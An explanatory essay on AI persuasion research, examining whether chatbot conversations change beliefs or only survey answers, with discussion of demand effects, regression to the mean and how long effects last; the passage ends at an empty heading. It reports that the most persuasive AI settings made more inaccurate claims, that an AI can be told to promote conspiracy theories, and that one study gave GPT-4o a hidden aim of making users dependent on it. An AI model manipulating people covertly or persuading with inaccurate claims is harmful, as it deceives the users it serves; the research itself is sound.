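# Measuring whether conversations with AI change what people believe or only how they phrase it

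## What separates a changed belief from a changed way of putting it?

People who discuss a political or scientific question with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer survey questions about it differently afterwards. In the past few years, researchers have run a growing number of experiments to measure how much their answers change. Participants usually rate a statement, talk with the AI for some minutes and rate the statement again, and the researchers count the difference between the two ratings as persuasion. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) write in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that most studies work this way. They grant that the method is good at establishing cause, but object that it leaves out how the persuasion happens, for instance whether a participant weighed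 the argument or simply deferred to an AI that seemed knowledgeable.

An older, underlying problem is that ratings are imperfect evidence of belief. People give them because someone asks, and their answers can reflect things unrelated to what they think, or a deliberate attempt to mislead.

A belief is what a person takes to be true, with more or less confidence. For example, someone might believe that a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment from the state to everyone) would lead many people to stop working. An attitude is how far the person favours or opposes something, such as introducing that payment. Belief and attitude are different, because two people can agree on every fact about a basic income and still disagree on whether they want one. A consideration is any reason or fact that bears on the attitude. Expression is what other people can observe, such as a number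 on a scale or a sentence typed into a chat window.

Researchers do not always keep to these distinctions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) call their outcome "belief", but they asked participants how much they agreed with a proposition, for example that social media are making people stupid. Someone can agree with that because they have a considered view about attention spans, or just because they dislike social media.

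### Four people who move from 40 to 55

Suppose four people each rate a universal basic income at 40 on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour). Each then talks to an AI that argues for the policy, and afterwards all four rate it at 55.

Ruth has changed her position: she favours a basic income somewhat more than she did, and would tell her sister so. Omar has different reasons in mind. He used to think of the cost and of people who would give up work, but the AI spent ten minutes on carers and workers between jobs, and he now thinks of them first. Greta's view is the same, but she describes it differently. She arrived with what she called serious doubts, then adopted the phrase "cautious support" after the AI used it for a view much like hers, and that phrase seems to belong a little above the middle of the scale. Tom has changed only the answer he gives the researchers,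 because he guessed that they hoped the AI would persuade him. A change like Tom's is called a demand effect.

The two ratings are identical for all four, so a researcher needs another question, and a different one exposes each person. Tom should go back to 40 if he meets the same item in a survey that seems to have nothing to do with the AI study. Omar should go back if an interviewer first has him list the case against. For Greta the researcher needs a question that her new phrase cannot help her answer, such as what monthly sum, if any, the state should pay every adult. If all four named $200 before the conversation and were pure cases of their kind, their replies afterwards would look like this:

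| | Same question, seemingly unrelated survey | Same question, after listing the case against | Monthly sum for every adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 55 | 55 | $300 |
| Omar | 55 | 40 | $300 |
| Greta | 55 | 55 | $200 |
| Tom | 40 | 55 | $300 |

Real people rarely fit just one of these cases. Listing the case against would probably lower Ruth's rating a little too, and someone can resemble both Omar and Tom. People's reasons can also change while their ratings stay the same. Suppose a man opposes a basic income because it would make people idle, and after the conversation opposes it because it would push up rents. If he answers 40 both times, a study that records only ratings will show no effect on him. Researchers who study public deliberation therefore also count the reasons people can give for each side, a measure they call argument repertoire.

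### People who answer without an opinion

The table assumes that each of the four had an opinion to begin with. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, gave reason to doubt this for a large part of the public. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same political questions three times over four years. A person's first answer predicted the third about as well as the second answer did. If people had changed their minds gradually, answers two years apart would have resembled each other more than answers four years apart. The only sensible explanation Converse could think of was that a hard core of people held fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. This "black and white" model fitted the data almost perfectly on a question about whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. It fitted the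 other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a small group of people who really had changed their minds.

People can give the same answer in repeated interviews without holding an opinion. Suppose 100 people are asked a yes-or-no question on which 20 hold an opinion and 80 answer by tossing a coin. (Converse estimated that fewer than 20 per cent of the electorate had a real opinion on the government-or-business question.) Over three interviews, the 20 with an opinion never change their answer. About one in four of the other 80 also give the same answer all three times by chance, which adds another 20 people. Half of the 40 people who answer consistently therefore have no opinion.

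Converse found that people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers to the same question about it, which suggests that vague questions alone don't explain erratic answers. In *Belief systems today*, Kinder (2006) reviewed four decades of later work and argued that attitudes held with conviction deserve at least as much study as these "nonattitudes". Experiments with AI would do well to ask people, before the conversation starts, how sure they are and whether they have ever thought about the issue. Many have never thought about a basic income, for example. If someone with no view moves from 40 to 55, both answers may be random, or the conversation may have given that person a first opinion, which is a real effect but hardly a changed belief.

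### Answers as samples of what comes to mind

Other political scientists resisted Converse's conclusion. They argued that people do have stable attitudes, and that their answers vary because of measurement error, since it is hard to fit an attitude to the vague wording of a survey item. Greta's trouble with the scale is of this kind. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both views. They thought Converse's theory was too extreme for ordinary issues. They also thought that calling the variation "error" left too much unexplained, because by all estimates error made up half or more of the variation in a typical item.

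People's survey answers can vary over time and with the order of the questions. In a 1980 panel, only 45 to 55 per cent of people gave the same answer six months apart, when about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of Americans would let communist reporters into the United States, compared with 73 per cent of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia.

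Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people hold opposing considerations on most issues. When an interviewer asks a question, people average over the considerations that come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. One of their illustrations, taken from Jennifer Hochschild's long interviews about equality, is very close to the basic income case. Vincent Sartori could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought the rich were mostly undeserving, but he was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work, and his answer depended on which of these opinions he was thinking about. Another respondent, a teacher, called in May for more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, he or she wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention the crisis.

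In the model, Omar can reach 55 without gaining or losing any considerations. Suppose he holds four considerations in favour of a basic income and six against, and each favourable one scores 100 and each unfavourable one 0. If all ten are equally likely to come to mind, his answers will average 40. If the conversation makes each favourable consideration 1.83 times as likely to come to mind as each unfavourable one, the average becomes 100 × (4 × 1.83) / (4 × 1.83 + 6), or about 55. As the conversation fades from memory, his average drifts back to 40. If the AI had instead told him something he had never heard, his set of considerations would have changed, perhaps permanently, but his rating that day could have been the same.

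Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey in which interviewers asked about job guarantees, government services and aid to Black Americans, and also had people discuss each question in their own words. When interviewers made people stop and think before answering, roughly three quarters showed some sign of conflict. The balance of people's remarks correlated with their answers, at about 0.70 on average when they explained themselves just after answering and about 0.40 when they talked first. Zaller and Feldman attributed much of that gap to coding errors, but it is also what one would expect if people who have just picked an answer tend to mention the reasons that suit it. They conceded that the correlations do not prove that the thoughts caused the answers, and cited psychologists who hold that people often recall a verdict they reached long ago instead of forming one on the spot. The same caution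 applies to a participant's own account of why the AI changed her mind.

If the theory is broadly right, Ruth and Omar differ less than they seemed to. Neither has a single true number that a perfect survey could record. Ruth's balance of considerations now produces a higher answer on most occasions, whatever she was thinking about a minute earlier. Checking this takes more than one question on one afternoon.

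### Saying it and accepting it

Researchers have studied cases like Tom's. In 1958 the psychologist Herbert Kelman asked whether a persuasive message had produced only public conformity or private acceptance as well, because nobody could predict what people would do later without knowing which. His earlier experiment had shown that the two can move in opposite directions. Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recalls how seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views and then wrote essays. The pupils who were strongly encouraged to support the speaker, and promised a reward for it, wrote the essays that followed the speaker most closely. But on questionnaires given before and after, the pupils with more freedom changed their attitudes more, including those who had argued against the speaker in their essays.

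Kelman distinguished three ways of accepting influence. In compliance, a person says what is expected to get a good reaction, whatever he privately believes. In internalisation, he adopts an idea because it fits his own values, and his belief no longer depends on where the idea came from. Identification falls between the two. He believes what he says, but only as part of a relationship that matters to him, and the belief is inactive when he isn't thinking about that relationship. A devoted chatbot user might well hold beliefs in this way.

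The 1958 experiment turned these definitions into a test. Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. One speaker had power over things the students needed, another was someone they would want a connection with, a third was a credible expert, and the fourth had none of these advantages. The students then filled in three attitude questionnaires. The speaker could see their answers to the first. He could not see their answers to the second, but the situation still kept him in their minds. Neither condition applied to the third. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change only when he could see their answers, and those who had heard the attractive speaker showed one only while he was in their thoughts. Students who had heard the credible speaker showed a change on all three questionnaires. So a further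 test for Tom can be to ask him the same question, in the same words, when there is nobody he might want to please.

Passing that test does not show that a person has understood anything. In *Processes of Opinion Change*, Kelman (1961) warned against equating internalisation with rationality. His example was an authoritarian who internalises racist attitudes because they fit his paranoid worldview. Converse similarly distinguished knowing what goes with what from knowing why. He supposed that most Americans of his day had absorbed the notion that Communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if more than a quarter even tried to explain the connection. Ruth could be sincere and steady at 55 and still be unable to say why a basic income would help carers.

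### What an experiment can subtract

In a pre/post design, researchers ask people the same questions before and after an experience. AI persuasion studies use this design, and so do deliberative polls, which survey a random sample of citizens before and after organised discussion. On its own, the design cannot show that the experience caused a change, because people also see the news, have second thoughts, or react to the questionnaire. Converse reports an experiment by William McGuire in which students answered a long questionnaire with a few logically connected statements scattered through it. Answering it was enough to make their answers more consistent a week later, even though nobody had pointed out the connections.

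A control group shows how people would have answered without discussing the topic with the AI. Researchers randomly assign some participants to discuss the topic with the AI and others to have an unrelated conversation or none. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything else. In the study by Moore and colleagues, a control participant might rate the statement about social media and then discuss with the AI whether dogs are better than cats.

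Their design also shows why a control group is needed. The AI argued for a statement if the participant's first rating was 50 or lower, and against it otherwise. Suppose one of Converse's coin-tossers, who picks numbers at random, first answers 20. His next number will on average be nearer 50, so he will appear to have moved toward the AI's position. Control participants scored by the same rule show the same drift, so the researchers can subtract it.

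Suppose 200 people rate a basic income and are randomly assigned to two groups of 100. The AI group's average rises from 40 to 55, and the control group's rises from 40 to 43. The effect of the conversation is the difference between the two rises, 15 − 3 = 12 points. To compare this with studies that use other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group. If the SD is 30 points, the effect is 12/30, or 0.4 SD. An effect of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5 is also 0.4 SD. But the SD depends on who is in the sample. Among people who mostly agreed from the start, it might be 15 points, and the same 12-point effect would be 0.8 SD, so it is safer to know the effect in both points and SDs.

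An average also obscures whose ratings changed. Moore and colleagues asked people for a new rating after every message from the AI, which let them separate 44 people whose ratings hardly changed from 40 whose ratings shifted a good deal early on and then moved partway back.

But even a perfect control group can't tell us which of the four people we have. An AI group made up of a hundred Ruths would give the same result as one made up of a hundred Toms, 12 points and 0.4 SD. The people who chatted about dogs had no hint of what the researchers hoped to hear about a basic income, so comparing the groups doesn't remove whatever Tom added to the 12 points out of politeness.

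## How far do AI conversations move survey answers, and for how long?

Researchers have done this subtraction many times, for questions about conspiracy theories, government policies and presidential candidates. A conversation of about ten minutes usually moves the average answer by 4 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. On policy questions, most of that movement fades within months.

### Conspiracy theories

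Much of this work follows the pattern of an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The AI then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to the participant's evidence. A control group talked to the same AI about a neutral subject.

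Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20 per cent on average, so someone who started at 80 would typically end near 64. It was still about as low two months later. This was surprising because influential theories held that conspiracy beliefs meet psychological needs and therefore resist evidence. Costello and colleagues suspected that earlier attempts had failed because they used evidence that was too weak and too general. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 of them true and one misleading.

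Their main measure has a weakness, since participants were rating the AI's summary of what they thought. A man who believes the moon landings were faked might, like Greta, come to find the one-sentence version too crude and rate it lower while keeping most of the theory. But participants also became somewhat less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories, which they rated in fixed wording, so dissatisfaction with the summary's wording can't be the whole explanation.

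Later experiments used more demanding comparisons. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Some discussed their claim with an AI, some had a control conversation, and others just read a statement that the claim was incorrect. The statement told people which answer the researchers thought was right but gave no arguments for it. The AI dialogues lowered confidence in the claims more than the statement did, which is hard to explain if participants were only giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

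In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, researchers describe a similar test on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when the theories about it were new. Dialogues also lowered belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories, according to ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. (ADL, the Anti-Defamation League, is an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.)

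Across nine trials, AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 SD, which would be 13.5 points if the SD were 30 points, as in the basic income example. This average comes from the first release, in November 2026, of the AI Trials Observatory, a review in which Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg pool trials of this kind and which they update as new experiments appear. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) use the average as a benchmark for their own results in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. It covers only attempts to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI with the opposite instructions can raise belief in a conspiracy theory.

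### Policies and candidates

Experiments on politics mostly measure attitudes rather than beliefs. The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). It consisted of three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

Participants first rated three statements about an issue from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the same statements again. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes, so most seem to have been interested enough to continue.

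In the average condition, agreement was 9.4 points higher than in the control group. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. The researchers used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, training and instructions was predicted to be the most persuasive. In those conversations, the effect was 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

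Some models were much more persuasive than others, and size wasn't the main reason. Two versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI then offered in ChatGPT, were probably the same size but differed in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. The older version moved people by 8.6 points and the newer one by 11.8. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o's. They had it draft at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade.

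Velez and colleagues obtained a similar result in the United States, on the policy that Ruth, Omar, Greta and Tom were asked about. In one part of their study, an AI openly argued against each participant's view of a universal basic income, while a control group chatted about autumn. The single conversation moved answers by 0.36 SD. That was 0.49 points on their five-point scale, or about 12 points if the scale is stretched to run from 0 to 100. They then imagined a ballot on a basic income of $1,500 a month, and counted anyone who supported it as a yes and everyone else as a no. On that count the same conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, because many people had started close to the dividing line. (A chatbot that only slipped in arguments during eight weeks of ordinary use had about a tenth of the effect, 0.034 SD.)

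Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the American experiment, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved by about 10 points. Most Americans had probably heard the main arguments about Donald Trump by the autumn of 2024, which may explain much of the gap. Even 4 points is a lot for politics. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes these effects as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

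### AI against champion debaters

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how much a person could change someone's answers in the same few minutes. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, summarised by Tadepalli, found AI and humans about equally persuasive, but results varied widely between studies, and the humans weren't necessarily skilled persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who were skilled at persuasion.

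Researchers held a tournament in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the best tenth to compete against AI. They also hired 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the policies to be discussed, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants rated a policy, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated the policy again. Control participants chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

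| Who did the persuading | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row covers 43 of the debaters, who spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50 per cent more factual claims, but their improvement of about 1 point was too small to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. In another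 experiment, AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers.

The AI's lead over human debaters is less suspect than its total effect, because both groups in each comparison heard arguments for the same position. A participant like Tom could guess the study's aim whether he was talking to a debater or to a machine.

### More claims, more movement

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore ran another version in which they held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, while the unrestricted one made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average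 number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

This fits the earlier British experiments, in which Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models one of eight sets of instructions, including one that encouraged storytelling. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, did worse than the bare instruction. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

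Both experiments changed more than the number of claims. A model asked for facts probably also sounds more authoritative, and the restricted AI wrote less and kept people waiting. Length alone is a poorer explanation, since the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when the researchers considered both together. It's still unclear why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim might persuade them a little. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take a large number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

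What has changed in a person's mind depends heavily on which explanation is right. Under the first two, participants acquire reasons, even if they later forget them, while under the third they mostly defer to whoever seems to know more. Wardle and colleagues complained that persuasion studies leave this last possibility open.

In the 2025 experiments, a fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of the AI's claims as accurate, but the most persuasive settings were among the least accurate. In the 500 conversations from those settings, almost 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, and its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

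When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive, so falsehoods may not persuade better than facts. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model under pressure to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence. Worryingly, participants in the 2026 experiments whose partner made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly any more likely to think that the partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

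### Tailoring and conversation

So far, using what an AI knows about a person seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and written reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. Hopkins and colleagues found no significant difference between dialogues tailored to participants' values and dialogues tailored to information.

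Both results are compatible with the success of Costello and colleagues, whose AI responded to the evidence each participant gave. Any conversational AI will respond to objections as people type them. The personalisation experiments show that giving it information about the person beforehand adds little.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments in which AI argued against participants' existing views. The experiments compared four kinds of persuasion, varying whether the AI customised its message and whether participants could interact with it. All four changed attitudes compared with a control group, but neither customisation nor interaction added much to the effect of a single generic message.

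Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that conversation is clearly more persuasive than a written message, and point out that the studies that found otherwise were smaller. In their research, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, an increase of 41 per cent. With GPT-4.5, a later model, the advantage was 3.6 points, or 52 per cent.

The two sets of results differ less than they appear to. If 2.9 points is a 41 per cent improvement, the written message must have moved answers by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. Most of the movement therefore didn't require a conversation, and a smaller experiment could easily miss the other 3 points. The conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, so the AI could make many more claims than fit in 200 words, which may explain some of their advantage.

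### What remains after weeks and months

Researchers have gone back to participants after intervals ranging from about a week to most of a year.

| Experiment | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy theories | 10 days and 2 months | Nearly all |
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o only | British policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
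| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuaders | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders | British policies | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The three-week figure comes from a side experiment in which Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot presented social media favourably to some participants and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 SD at first and 0.101 SD three weeks later.

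The longest follow-up is also the least precise. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the contests between AI and human persuaders rated the policies again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About two thirds of the original participants came back. Those who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, so the comparison between the two groups is probably fair. However, the follow-up wasn't preregistered.

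The effect on policy attitudes seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, it lost three fifths of its size in the first month. At that rate, only about a hundredth of one per cent would be left after ten months, but another study found 14 per cent left. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and instructions, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

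Zaller and Feldman's theory would predict a pattern like this. The fast early loss would come mostly from people like Omar, who go back to their old habits of thought, and the remaining change would come from people who heard a consideration that was new to them. None of the experiments above tested this directly, and the effect could also fade for other reasons, such as people hearing the other side's arguments again in the weeks after the study.

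Belief in conspiracy theories is the exception, since it stayed lower for at least two months. This may be partly because it is a belief rather than an attitude. Someone who learns that the photograph he relied on has an ordinary explanation has lost a piece of evidence, and reading the news won't restore it. Support for a tax depends instead on how people weigh several considerations. A conversation can change that balance without removing any of them, so the next article about household bills can reverse the change. But this is a guess, because the experiments in the table also differ in their samples, their models and how strongly participants held their views at the start.

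### What a lasting answer can show

A change that lasts for months is good evidence that participants weren't just being polite. Someone who had agreed only out of politeness would have to remember, perhaps ten months later, that they had discussed the policy and that someone had wanted them to agree with it, and would have to care enough to oblige again. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same argument, and add that careless answering is hard to square with lasting effects, because it would affect the control group just as much. A few people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it to look consistent, but that is much harder after ten months than after ten days.

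However, the argument covers only the part of the effect that lasts, which was 1.9 of the 12.9 points at the longest follow-up. The other 11 points may have included all of the change due to politeness, along with a good deal of sincere persuasion that wore off. A fading effect doesn't prove that people were pretending. Omar, for example, meant his answer when he gave it, and he would have gone back to 40 anyway.

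How long a changed survey answer lasts is even weaker evidence of understanding. Next year Ruth may remember that she came to accept the idea but have forgotten why, and Greta may be using her new phrase out of habit.

One result suggests that participants weren't entirely passive. The AI's effect shrank to 14 per cent of its original size and the human persuaders' to 5 per cent, although Hackenburg and colleagues had thought the AI's might fade faster. Psychologists have generally found that attitudes fade sooner when people form them without much thought, and the AI sent long messages almost instantly, which left little time to come up with objections. The comparison is weak evidence, because the humans' remaining effect was so close to zero that its share is very uncertain. The same participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so some may have held an opinion based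 on an invented statistic for ten months. The follow-up asked the same three attitude questions as before, so it doesn't show which reasons they had kept.

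## Can the answer move while the opinion stays the same?

A change that lasts for months is unlikely to come from politeness, but most of the effect on policy questions has faded by then. Researchers therefore have to test other explanations directly to learn how much of the immediate change is sincere. Participants may be trying to please the researcher, siding with their party, answering partly at random, or interpreting the answer scale differently than before. Participants who want to look consistent can also hide a real change of opinion.

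### Obliging the researcher

In 1962 the psychologist Martin Orne argued that people in experiments try to be "good subjects", who work out what the researcher expects and behave accordingly. In an AI persuasion study, someone like Tom can easily guess what the researchers expect, because he hears ten minutes of arguments for one side.

The standard test is to tell some participants the hypothesis. If people like to help the researcher, those who know the hypothesis should show a larger effect. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments online with more than 12,000 people. One measured whether Americans prefer news from outlets that favour their own party. Some participants learned nothing about its purpose, while others got a hint or a full statement of the hypothesis. In another version, the researchers told some participants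 that they expected people to choose friendly outlets, and told others that they expected the opposite. None of this information made the expected result detectably stronger.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some people a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the offer increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. It made no detectable difference among participants supplied by the survey firm Qualtrics. People who had guessed the purpose of one experiment, 38 per cent of the sample, showed a 6-point larger effect in the next, though this could have been chance. Mummolo and Peterson calculated that, in a bad case, these people could have raised the average effect by about 2 points (0.38 × 6).

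Inattention may be why people don't help the researcher. Gaurav Sood's work on noisy online surveys suggests this less comforting explanation, and *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses it. Mummolo and Peterson's own checks give it some support. About a third of the people who had no information could pick the right hypothesis from a list, and in the first two surveys, stating the hypothesis explicitly raised that share by only 10 to 22 percentage points.

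People who talk to an AI are probably more attentive than survey participants, because they have to write replies. Mummolo and Peterson point out that participants in most survey experiments see only one version of the materials and can't observe a researcher's manner, so they struggle to work out which answer would help the researcher. This is easier in a conversation with an AI, because the AI's position is plain. Mummolo and Peterson's result is therefore only partly reassuring about Tom.

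In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 standard economics tasks. The limits they estimated on demand effects averaged 0.13 SD. If an AI conversation produced a demand effect that large, it would account for about a third of the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues measured for a basic income. The comparison is loose because some of the economics tasks were games played for money, where doing what the researchers seem to want can cost participants money.

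### Taking a side

Some people show support for their party by giving answers they don't believe. Researchers can test for this by paying for correct answers. Mummolo and Peterson cite an experiment by John Bullock and colleagues in which small payments halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. So at least half of that gap came from answers people wouldn't have given if accuracy had mattered more to them.

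Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, showed Americans small falls in unemployment and inflation and asked whether things had got better, stayed about the same or got worse. The question mentioned either President Obama, a Democrat, or the Republican Congress. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the same figures 5 to 10 points lower when the question mentioned the opposing party. They could see the figures, so they can't have been disagreeing about them. They may have been making a political point, or expecting more from the other party before they would call a change "better".

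In an AI study, partisan answers can bias the result in either direction. Suppose a Republican rates the claim that the 2020 election was stolen at 95, mostly out of loyalty. After a friendly conversation, he might lower his rating to 80 without having believed either number. Another man might be persuaded but still answer 95. Paying participants for correct answers could help here, because there are facts about vote counts, but a question about whether to support a basic income has no correct answer.

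In the published peer review of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the study by Lin and colleagues, a referee raised a related worry that moving from 100 to 98 may be a small, easy concession. The referee suggested looking separately at people who had crossed the middle of the scale. That makes courtesy a less likely explanation, but it also leaves out people whose views changed, but not by enough to cross it.

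### Drifting back toward the average

The coin-tosser who seems to move toward the AI's position is an extreme case of regression to the mean, which happens whenever researchers select people for extreme answers that were partly due to chance.

Suppose the average rating of a basic income is 50, and a researcher invites only people who rate it at 80. Some of them would say 80 on most days. Others are usually nearer 70 but happened to be thinking about carers. Next time they will be thinking about something else, so the group's average will fall although nobody has had a change of heart. If ratings are equally spread out on both occasions, and *r* is the correlation between them, the expected second rating is

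average + *r* × (first rating − average).

If the correlation between the first and second answers is 0.8 and the overall average is 50, people who first scored 80 have an expected second score of 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74. The group drops by 6 points without talking to anyone. With a correlation of 0.5, it drops by 15.

Answers seem to drift little within a single session. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) studied spoken conversations about feminism and included a control group who recorded their own views instead of talking to an AI. The control group's ratings before and after had a correlation of 0.94, so someone who first gave a rating of 80 would be expected to give about 78 the second time.

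The size of the drift matters for studies that select strong believers. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject. They kept 955 people, all at least 50 per cent confident in their belief, and had GPT-4o argue against each person's belief. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, from about 85, and confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5. Every participant went through the debate, so the researchers had no comparison group with which to estimate the drift and subtract it. If the general average were 50 and the correlation 0.94, drift would explain about 2 of the 10 points.

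A later experiment suggests that even 2 points is too much. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, selected people in nearly the same way but had a control group chat with the AI about their experiences with the fire department. The control group's confidence rose by 0.8 points.

Chance is a bigger problem when researchers count movement in any direction. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conditions the model had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on it. People's ratings of a related statement moved by an average of 15.7 points, up or down, on a 100-point scale. But the median change was close to zero, and the standard deviation was about 22 points. Random changes that followed a bell curve around zero with the same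 standard deviation would have an average size of about 17.5 points, so the 15.7-point average is not evidence of influence on its own.

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of measure but included a comparison group, whose members read an opposing statement and could search the web. That group's ratings moved by 0.75 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.87 among people who debated a standard chatbot and 0.93 among people who debated a chatbot that had personal information about them. The differences were too small to distinguish from chance in a study of 266 people.

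### Remembering the first answer

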